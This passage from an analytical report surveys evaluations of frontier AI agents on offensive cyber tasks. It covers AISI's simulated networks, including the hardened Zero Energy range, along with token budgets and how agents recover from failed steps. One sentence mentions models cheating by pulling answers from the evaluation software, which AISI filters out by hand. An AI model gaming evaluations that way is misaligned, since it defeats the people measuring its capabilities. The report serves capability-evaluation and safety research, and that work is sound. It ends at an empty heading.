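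The coders also disagreed about the causes of some failures. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. On a trial set of 60 runs, the two coders reached 0.83 for drift, 0.70 for repetition and 0.64 for false verification, but only 0.59 for the most common cause, the failure to build a working exploit. Average agreement across the causes fell from 0.71 on the trial set to 0.65 on the full set, and a third expert helped to settle the disputes. Another pair of coders could easily have changed differences of a few percentage points between the two models.

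Automatic labels are not necessarily more reliable. Erdem's script recorded outages at Anthropic as refusals, and an early draft of the paper reported that Claude refused to continue in 42 percent of runs. A manual check of the logs showed that Claude had never refused.

Two different scaffolds share the name PentestAgent. Yu and colleagues studied an open-source project from GitHub, while Deng and colleagues tested a separate academic system with several cooperating agents, so their results can't be compared to show progress from one model to the next. The labels also don't show how often an agent repeated a mistake or what it did afterwards. A run in which the agent tried a dead end twice and then found a better approach looks the same in the tables as one in which it never stopped trying it.

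## Successive models on the same tasks and simulated networks

The audits of failed runs stop at GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. Records of how far agents got on fixed tasks cover a longer period. The longest is from AISI, the UK institute, which has tested leading models since November 2023 and had tested more than 30 by late 2025. Its results are mostly completion rates, which could rise because agents fail fewer steps or because they recover from more failures. Some recent results are strong enough, though, to set a minimum for how well an agent must have recovered.

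### Short tasks

AISI's short tasks are self-contained exercises where an agent must find and exploit a weakness, for example in a website or compiled program. The institute sorts them into four levels by how much experience a person would need. Apprentice tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert tasks usually require more than ten years.

In late 2023, the best models succeeded in fewer than 9 percent of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. AISI put the figure at 50 percent in its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task.

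Progress was faster in the months that followed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a summary of AISI's results, gives average pass rates on the expert-level tasks of an advanced suite of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. These may not be the same expert tasks as in the 2025 report, so the figures don't exactly continue the earlier trend.

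An agent that solves a task after twenty broken scripts gets the same score as one whose first script works. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's methods, Ghanem (2025) described it as a limitation of CTFs that they show only whether the agent finds the flag. AISI's staff therefore also examine trajectories, or use automatic graders to summarise where agents get stuck. Using graders is practical even for thousands of runs.

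They also give an agent hints between its actions. Ghanem presented this as a way to learn how close a model is to solving a task, but it could also help to explain a failure to recover. A stuck agent that recovers after a single hint probably had the skill to carry out the step but lacked the diagnosis or the idea, while one that stays stuck after being told what to try lacks the skill. Ghanem described the results as qualitative, and the published success rates do not include them.

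CTFs also give an agent little reason to abandon one approach and pivot to another. Ghanem pointed out that they rarely contain substantial false leads, and that an agent can often map the whole exercise with one quick scan because every machine is visible to every other. The rise in apprentice-level success is therefore better evidence that agents improved at first attempts and repairs than that they improved at pivoting.

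### Time horizons under a fixed budget

AISI also uses the short tasks to calculate time horizons. At a success rate of 50 percent, the horizon grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, at success rates of both 50 and 80 percent. In February 2026 AISI lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, using the 80 percent success rate and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task.

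Over a year, doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by 2.8, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. Part of the difference between the two estimates may come from the choice of period, since the newer trend starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024 and the chart in the trends report goes back to 2023.

The newer estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. The human times are less certain, because experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks and AISI used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those.

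Other data show a similar pace. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, studied offensive cyber tasks with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In that study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50 percent horizon of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

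Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in every attempt, even with the cap, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI can't say how much further these models' horizons extend, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours.

Recovering from errors uses tokens, which are capped, so a model's horizon can grow because it makes fewer errors, recovers from more of them, or needs less text to recover. GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve its remaining long task under the cap, but it solved the task on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. In the failed attempts, it had probably run out of tokens before it ran out of things to try, and a score at 2.5 million tokens does not distinguish this from a permanent dead end.

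The scaffold also affects how many tokens an agent needs. In a separate test, AISI improved one model's scaffold by changing the command-line tool, the instructions and the way the agent handled long tasks. The agent then needed only about 13 percent as many tokens to reach the same 25 percent success rate on a set of development tasks. It may have spent less time on dead ends, or it may just have done the same work more concisely. AISI measures time horizons with a simple scaffold, which understates what the models can do but leaves less of the recovery to the surrounding software.

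The curve would look much the same if training on agent tasks or newer security knowledge had mattered more than extended reasoning, so the trend's start in late 2024 does not show that extended reasoning caused it.

### From single flags to whole networks

The trends report gives results for the first three of nine flags in an early cyber range. Models increasingly found the easiest of the three, but their success rates on the second and third remained low. AISI tested each flag in isolation, so these low rates did not come from errors accumulating over the whole attack. The models struggled even with the shorter sequences of actions that individual flags required.

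Ghanem explained why the institute was moving to ranges. On a realistic network, firewalls separate the machines, and an agent has to do a lot of reconnaissance to learn what is there. It may find a document in one place that is useful only in another, or link several weaknesses together, find that they lead nowhere, and have to backtrack. A range tests pivoting in a way that most CTFs do not. It also tests memory, because an agent can return only to an alternative it still has a record of.

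AISI has used two such ranges to compare models over time. The Last Ones is the 32-step corporate network introduced in the first section. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the designers have left a route for the agent to find. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the cap for the short tasks.

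The comparison on The Last Ones starts with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got through only the early steps. The later results are:

| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones, of 32 | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
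| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | not given | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from AISI's later post. Digital Watch gives 2 of 10 from the institute's first report on the model.

#### Where the incomplete runs stopped

Most of Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from its three complete attempts. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total, and the three complete attempts account for 96 of those. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the Opus 4.6 average of 16.

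If every step had been equally hard, a model that completed three runs in ten would have averaged about 12 steps in its incomplete runs. The actual incomplete runs got further. One explanation is that the early steps were easy, a few hard steps in the middle or later part of the attack stopped most of the runs, and an agent that got past those could often finish.

In that case the same model, with the same instructions, overcame the hard steps in some runs and not in others, so it had the skills the attack required at least some of the time. The other runs might have got stuck because the agent never abandoned a poor approach, which would be a failure to recover. But the agent might also have happened to choose the right approach immediately in the successful runs, with no need to recover. Finding out would require reading the trajectories around the hard steps.

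#### Two versions of one model

Mythos Preview did not complete the Cooling Tower range in AISI's first evaluation. It got stuck in the office IT section before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. A version saved later in the model's development completed the range in three of ten attempts.

This comparison is narrower than most because two checkpoints of one model probably share much of their initial training, where a model acquires most of its general knowledge. A difference in their results would then more likely come from later training, when developers usually apply reinforcement learning. But AISI does not say what Anthropic changed, and the later training could also have included security material.

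The samples are also small. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as that between three and six successes would appear by chance in more than a third of such comparisons. The first completion of Cooling Tower shows that the later version could get past whatever had stopped the earlier one, but not how much more reliable the model had become.

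### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. This result is the clearest sign in AISI's record that agents can now get past failed steps without help.

#### The network and the goal

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. The company's corporate, management and research systems are in three separate parts of the network. Protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated security software on the machines and a dedicated workstation for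 administrators.

The largest change from the older ranges is that the designers did not build in an attack path for the agent to find. They also tried to anticipate attacks and had experts review the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can discover and exploit an attack path in such a network by themselves.

The agents started on a machine with access to the network but without login credentials for it. AISI gave them only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. They had no internet access.

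#### The results

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months building and securing the range and had expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

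The gap between the models is far too large to be luck, unlike the differences on The Last Ones. Twelve successes in twelve runs still leave some doubt about reliability, because they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

#### How the agents worked

In its technical report, AISI describes the two successful models as doing original research. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned about different systems, and "built or repaired their own tools". AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

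Fixing a broken tool is a form of repair. Testing hypotheses is closely related to pivoting, because an agent that runs an experiment has to be ready to drop its idea if the result contradicts it. After a failed step, a well-designed experiment helps the agent decide what to try next. In many of the audited runs, agents instead kept adjusting a request without checking whether they were sending it to the right place.

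AISI's description shows that the agents did these things, but not how often they did them or how many experiments ended in dead ends. It also doesn't show how the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, behaved. That model may have formed hypotheses too but chosen worse ones, or it may have kept trying familiar techniques.

The agents' work relied on knowledge of cryptography, network protocols and the inner workings of operating systems. They had no internet access, so they had to combine what they already knew with what they learned from their experiments. Greater security knowledge could therefore explain the result about as well as better reasoning or more practice at agent tasks.

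#### The conditions

The models ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. AISI warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. Running without safeguards is better for measuring recovery, because with them on, a refusal in the middle of a run would look like a failure to recover.

The network's automated protections were running, but there was no human or AI security team to respond to the agents. AISI had to switch off one group of built-in Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so the agents had fewer ways in than they would have at most companies, but also less to search through.

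A misconfigured router also let the agents reach protected internal services without first compromising an external machine, as Zorz explains. In effect, they started like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network but no credentials. The next version of the range will separately test starts from outside and inside the network.

The mistake may have removed the part of the attack where the agents would have failed most often, leaving them fewer failures to recover from. It does not explain the gap between the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same opening. The agents that succeeded still had to find a way from those services to control of the research systems, without a planted weakness to guide them.

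### Irregular's private tasks

AISI's record contains little explicit discussion of recovery. The security company Irregular addressed it more directly in a late 2025 post. Success on its hard private tasks had risen from near zero to about 60 percent. Irregular named recovery from failures and pivoting as a core weakness of the models, but said newer ones could escape straightforward dead ends.

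The gain is more convincing because the tasks were private, so the models were much less likely to have seen solutions in training. Ghanem mentioned that participants in public CTFs often publish their solutions. An agent that remembers a solution has fewer failed steps to recover from.

The distinction between straightforward and harder dead ends also helps explain the audits. A dead end is straightforward when the target returns a clear error and there is an obvious alternative. Agents have more trouble leaving an approach that keeps producing partial results, or one that rests on a wrong belief from much earlier in the run. Irregular's observation suggests that models had become better at leaving straightforward dead ends by late 2025. At that time, GPT-5.1 still drifted in about half of its failed runs in the audit by Yu and colleagues.

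Irregular has since tested the two OpenAI models that differed sharply on Zero Energy. One of its three suites, CyScenarioBench, uses long scenarios to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including "recovery from intermediate failures". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate on this suite of 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

FrontierCyber, another of the suites, asks models to find unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware:

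| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The scores rose at every difficulty level except the highest, and by far the most on easy challenges. If the gain had come mainly from persisting through long and difficult attacks, one might have expected larger gains on the harder challenges. However, challenges that are harder for Irregular's experts are evidently not always harder for a model, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones.

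The third suite, which consists of short and well-defined tasks, left almost no room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all 22 medium and hard tasks at least once, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22. This measure therefore barely separated two models that differed completely on Zero Energy, and it did not capture whatever GPT-5.6 Sol lacked there.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 11 long scenarios at least once. If its average success rate of 27 percent comes from the same 11 scenarios and similar runs, it succeeded in only about 42 percent of its attempts at those seven, so it usually failed at attacks it had shown it could complete. These are the failures that better recovery could most plausibly prevent, because the model was capable of finding a working route. The same is true of Mythos Preview's incomplete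 runs on The Last Ones.

### How much recovery the results require

An agent that almost always completes a task with many unavoidable failures must be good at recovering from them. Suppose an agent must recover from *k* failed steps, by repair or by pivot, to finish a run, and recovers from each independently with probability *r*. Its success rate can then be at most *r* to the power *k*.

The lowest plausible success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy is 78 percent. If each run had one such failure, *r* would have to be at least 78 percent. With five it would have to be at least 95 percent, and with ten about 98 percent. So the agent either had very few failures that mattered or recovered from nearly all of them.

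Agents probably fail more than a few times on this range, because they have no credentials, no instructions about the route and no planted weakness to find, so they must try things that turn out not to work. The variation in run times also suggests this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took almost three times as long as its fastest, which would be odd if the agent knew the route from the start and followed it. Some of the variation could come from the speed of the computers that ran the model, but a large part probably came from the number and length of the detours.

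One weakness in the argument is that the unintended opening may have led every run to much the same easy path, where there could have been few failures to overcome. The argument also doesn't show how efficiently the agents recovered, since even an agent that tries every alternative in turn will eventually recover if its budget is large enough.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret, because a long attack magnifies differences between models. If a run contains ten such failures, an agent that recovers from 80 percent of them will finish only about one run in ten, and could easily finish none in a small set of runs. An agent could therefore score zero even if it recovers from most of its failed steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results on Irregular's scenarios suggest that it did recover from most of them. It is also possible that Zero Energy required one technique that the model could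 not work out. Thesis9 notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed the result.

Success rate no longer distinguishes GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, but the newer model's median run took 64 percent less time and cost 61 percent less. The newer model may have avoided dead ends, left them sooner, or worked faster. Evaluators could distinguish between these explanations by counting the approaches each agent abandoned and the tokens it used on each. For models that finish every run, these counts would be more informative than measuring the success rate again.

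Recovery is easier on all these ranges than it would be in a real intrusion, because the agent loses only time and tokens when a step fails. On a network with active defenders, repeated failures could reveal the agent, and the defenders could then remove its access or close the alternative it was about to try. An agent that does well by running many experiments might do much worse there. AISI said in its post on time horizons that it was adding active defences to its ranges, which would test whether agents can recover within a few attempts, as well as whether they can recover at all.

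## Tests that give agents larger budgets

A cap on tokens can stop an agent before it can recover from a failed step, as probably happened in GPT-5.5's failed attempts at one of AISI's longest tasks. Several groups have therefore given models much larger budgets on the same tasks to see which models keep solving more of them. If a model solves almost nothing new after its first million tokens, its unfinished runs have probably got stuck. A model that keeps solving new tasks may be recovering from failed steps or may just be slow.

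### How the design works

An evaluator doesn't need a separate run for every budget. One long run is enough, because the number of tokens the agent had used when it succeeded shows whether it would have finished within any smaller limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, write this as a curve. If run *i* succeeds after κᵢ tokens, its score at budget *t* is

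$$S_i(t) = 1 \text{ if } \kappa_i \le t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The success rate at each budget is the average over all runs. It can't fall as the budget grows, but it can level off, which means that no more of the unfinished runs are succeeding.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) did the same with money instead of tokens on Cybench, a public set of 39 CTFs. It replayed finished runs as if each had ended when its cost reached $0.80. The agents didn't know their budget, so a lower limit would not have changed how they worked.

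| Model | Success at $0.80 per run | Success with the full budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues write that a larger budget on these tasks usually allows longer exploration, more commands and more chances to recover from false starts. The most successful of the three models gained the least, though, because it had already solved nearly everything within the lower limit. A model that makes few errors, or recovers from them quickly, has little to gain from a larger budget, so a large gain is not a sign of good recovery unless the models start from similar scores.

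### Older models that stopped gaining

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports a joint study with Irregular. Each organisation ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used a form of compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a run when the run grows too long.

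The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success rates in AISI's tests rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. The older models also benefited, but less, and their success rates leveled off at smaller budgets.

AISI and Irregular link the earlier plateaus to trouble tracking the state of a run, recovering from failures and planning over long periods. This is an interpretation, since the post gives no counts of failed steps or recoveries. AISI can't say exactly how much of the change came from the models rather than the scaffold, but the models ran in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that much of the difference came from the models.

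Other studies describe what agents do after they stop making progress. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some repeated the same failing commands, and others started over several times. They rarely stored intermediate results, so they had to redo many steps. *CTFExplorer* (2026) tested systems that can start additional agents during a task. Successful runs were compact. The longest runs were mostly dead ends, in which the system kept starting new agents that each did a little work.

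*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an international joint testing exercise, reports that one unnamed model reached its token limit in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench tasks. Giving the model a substantially larger budget made almost no difference, so running out of tokens is weak evidence that an agent was about to succeed.

### Larger gains for newer models

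AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from July 2026, found that newer models gain more from extra budget than older ones do. A larger budget therefore raises the estimated speed of progress as well as the estimated level of capability. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget, it would double about every 2.9 months at the higher one.

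For frontier models, the larger budget raised the estimated 80 percent time horizon, the length of task a model completes with 80 percent success, from roughly 2 hours to 14. Lyptus Research found a similar effect at a 50 percent success rate. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from two million to ten million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI compare these gains across ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, from OpenAI's o3 to Claude Mythos Preview. Their cyber data cover 71 CTFs, with five runs per task and a cap of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at the cap. Newer models generally had a larger gain in success for each tenfold increase in tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and gain.

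The researchers then asked whether newer models solved more tasks, solved them more consistently, or solved them with less text. For a task of average difficulty, their fitted trends imply these changes between the oldest model and the newest:

| Measure | Change from oldest to newest |
| --- | --- |
| Chance that the model solves a task in at least two runs | up 49 percentage points |
| Success rate per run on the tasks it solves at least twice | up 22 percentage points |
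| Output tokens needed to solve one of those tasks | down 75% |

The second row is the most relevant to recovery because, as with Mythos Preview's incomplete runs on The Last Ones, the model has shown it can do these tasks.

The comparison in the last row is not quite fair, because newer models also solve harder tasks. Each of the ten models solved the same 27 tasks at least twice, and on those the newest model needed about 60 percent fewer output tokens than the oldest. As with the faster runs on Zero Energy, this reduction does not necessarily come from better recovery.

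#### Where extra budget helps

AISI says that the gains appear strongest where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in code, cyber and mathematics. An agent can run a script or test an exploit and see whether it works. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations in which the model gets no tools, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

This pattern fits the idea that recovery accounts for much of the gain, but being able to check their work isn't enough for agents to benefit from a larger budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks where agents can run code, increasing the budget from about 16 to 30 million tokens raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points. The benchmarks also differ in many other ways, including how much of their difficulty comes from the knowledge they require.

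Newer models' steeper gains from larger budgets may not extend to AI tasks in general either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest useful budget grows over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, there was also almost no link between a model's release date and its gain from a tenfold budget increase on HealthBench or on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Cyber tasks are among the clearest cases where newer models make better use of a larger budget.

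### What a late success can mean

An agent that succeeds after 30 million tokens may have recovered from a serious failure, progressed slowly and steadily, or tried nearly the same thing many times until it succeeded by chance.

Slow progress probably explains much of this. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour range from the previous section, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

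*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) has a similar example from attacks on encryption schemes. Its strongest model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, succeeded on 42 of the 49 first-tier tasks with two hours per task and on 47 with sixteen hours. The paper attributes the overall gain to having time to build and run attacks, not to any new ability in cryptanalysis, and an agent waiting for a long computation to finish isn't recovering from a failed step.

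Lucky retries are harder to rule out. To show how much budgets can matter, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. The larger budget would pay for 25 separate attempts at the smaller size. If each had a 5 percent chance, at least one would succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{25} \approx 0.72$$

Restarting would then be far better than one long run, and the rise to 30 percent would be no evidence of recovery. But the calculation assumes that every task has the same 5 percent chance. The average could also hide some tasks that the model can solve and many that it can't:

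| How an average of 5% could arise | Tasks solved at least once in 25 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Every task has a 5% chance | 72% |
| A third of tasks have a 15% chance, the rest none | 33% |
| A quarter of tasks have a 20% chance, the rest none | 25% |
| One task in 20 always succeeds, the rest never | 5% |

Restarts would do about as well as the long run in the second case but worse in the last two, where the agent would have to be gaining something from the long run that it could not get by starting again. An evaluator can't tell which case applies from the success rates at the two budgets, and needs to run repeated short attempts at each task to find out.

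A late success can also come from a prohibited shortcut, such as getting the answer from the evaluation software. AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it reviews trajectories by hand to keep such cases out of its published results.

#### Success after giving up

Some late successes do involve recovery. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) studied agents that had declared further progress impossible. In its 41 tasks, an agent tries to exploit known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each task has 16 capabilities that a program can verify, so partial progress counts. The researchers ran two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with a limit of 2,000 turns.

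When the agents could choose when to stop, DeepSeek stopped before using all its turns in 96.7 percent of runs, and MiMo did so in 92.7 percent. In other runs, where the scaffold prompted the agent to continue each time it stopped, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 to 4.90 verified capabilities, and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39.

Agents sometimes recorded that a capability was impossible and later achieved it. This happened in 10.6 percent of the cases that Kang and colleagues could compare for DeepSeek and 13.7 percent for MiMo. Agents that made no such judgement reached the same capabilities about twice as often. The judgement may have discouraged further attempts, or agents may have made it because the run was already going badly.

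Most of the benefit came early. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, about 42 percent of its turns were further attempts to stop. Changing how the scaffold managed the record of the run brought more progress. On the 21 tasks that Mythos Preview had fully solved in an earlier evaluation, MiMo covered 67 percent of the capabilities over three runs with this change. It covered 53 percent when the scaffold only prompted it to continue, and 32 percent when MiMo was allowed to stop.

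Nearly all of these agents would have stopped without the request to continue. The study therefore provides evidence that a model can sometimes recover after giving up when asked to continue, but not that it will do so by itself. It also doesn't compare older models with newer ones.

### Long runs against restarts

Restarting an agent is a crude substitute for having it change approach partway through an attempt. The agent loses everything it has learned, but it also drops its wrong assumptions. Restarting should help less if the agent recovers well by itself.

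McFadyen and colleagues tested this outside cyber security. They ran six models, three generations each from OpenAI and Anthropic, on five benchmarks. They compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had a tenth of the tokens each, and counted the ten as a success if any was correct. They also let agents submit more than one answer within a run. In half of the runs the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that the answer had been saved.

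| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Added by resubmission, no feedback | Added by resubmission, with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
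| HealthBench (medicine) | 50.1% | 78.4% | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |

Ten short runs did better than one long run on every benchmark, but only slightly on the three where the agent uses tools in an environment that keeps its changes. Those three are the most like an intrusion. On them, the short runs overtook the long run only when the total budget was close to its maximum, because with smaller budgets each short run ended before the agent could do the work.

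Newer models benefited less from restarts on all five benchmarks. One reason is that they already solved more tasks in a single run and had less room to improve. That can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run on TerminalBench. It must have solved some tasks by continuing past the point where the short runs ended. Newer models may have become better at recovering within a run, but slow progress on long tasks would produce the same result.

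*Interaction Scaling* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a small coding experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard tasks. With 1,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 80 percent of the tasks, and a loop in which the model revised its code after feedback solved 58 percent. With 5,000 tokens, the independent attempts solved 78 percent and the loop solved 93 percent. Revision needs some budget before it helps, but it can then fix problems that fresh attempts keep failing on.

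The comparison of long runs with restarts has not been made on AISI's CTFs, where it would bear most directly on intrusions.

### Telling the agent that it is wrong

Telling an agent whether its answer is correct helps to distinguish failures to notice errors from failures to fix them, because the agent then only has to find and correct the fault. If success rises sharply with this feedback, the agent could have fixed many of its errors but had not noticed them. If success hardly changes, the agent either already knew about its errors or could not fix them once told about them.

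McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback clearly improved success on Humanity's Last Exam and, by a smaller amount, on SWE-Bench Pro. The difference on the other three benchmarks was too small to distinguish from chance. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam came partly from guessing, because agents submitted many short answers and a run ended as soon as one was right.

The scaffold stopped a run when an agent submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. This ended almost all the failed runs with feedback on SWE-Bench Pro and about 60 percent of those on TerminalBench. The agents had been told that their earlier answers were wrong, so a failure to notice the errors does not explain why they repeated them.

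The scoring understates the benefit of noticing a wrong answer. A run without feedback counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. An agent could therefore get credit without knowing which answer was right.

McFadyen and colleagues left the cyber tasks out of this comparison because AISI had run them only with feedback. In a CTF, feedback would probably add little, since an agent usually knows whether it has found a flag. It is more likely to overlook a failure in the middle of an attack, such as a command that appeared to work but didn't. In a useful test for intrusions, the agent would be told which intermediate step had failed and would have to work out why.

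In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark built on real vulnerabilities, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fresh run at tasks they had failed. Each new run included a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why its result had not passed. Success rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, a modest gain given that the agents received part of the diagnosis as well as notice of the failure. Some of the gain may also come from lucky retries, because the researchers did not test a second attempt without the explanation.

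### What a success costs

Raising the budget eventually wastes money on runs that will never succeed. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. In one of its examples, a model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7 percent of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, so each success cost about $224. The measure is most useful where an attacker can retry freely and less useful where a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

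AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. At very small budgets almost no run succeeds. At large ones, more and more of the spending goes on runs that have made a fatal error or taken a fruitless path. If *F*(*b*) is the chance of success within budget *b* and *C*(*b*) is the cost per success at that budget, the lowest point comes where

$$\frac{F'(b)}{1 - F(b)} = \frac{1}{C(b)}$$

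The left side is the chance that a run which has not yet succeeded will do so with the next unit of spending. The right side is the average number of successes per unit of spending. Past the point where the two are equal, abandoning a run and starting again produces more successes for the same spending. If a model became better at escaping dead ends, the left side would stay high for longer, and spending per success would be lowest at a larger budget. Longer tasks would have the same effect, so a comparison between models needs to use the same tasks.

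Irregular's second example suggests that late recovery was rare on at least one challenge, which involved lateral movement and exploiting a known vulnerability. The average run cost $40.18 but the average successful run cost $7.15, so the agent succeeded fairly early or not at all. However, the success rate of 4.16 percent matches one success in 24 runs, so the example may rest on a single successful run.

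### Tasks on which newer models do worse

AISI notes in its follow-up post that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The figure comes from work AISI has not yet published, and the post does not explain why the newer models do worse.

Chance could account for some of the declines. If an old model solves a task half the time and a new one solves it 70 percent of the time, the new model will score lower in about 16 percent of comparisons based on five runs each. Some of the declines may be real, for example if a newer model commits more firmly to a wrong approach, but the figure alone does not establish this.

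Policy refusals can also make a newer model look less skilled to an evaluator who sees only the scores. In the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of 117 runs and scored 9.4 percent. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the model scored 87.2 percent, although other conditions may have changed between the two dates. Claude Fable 5 refused every run and scored zero.

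### Matching the budgets

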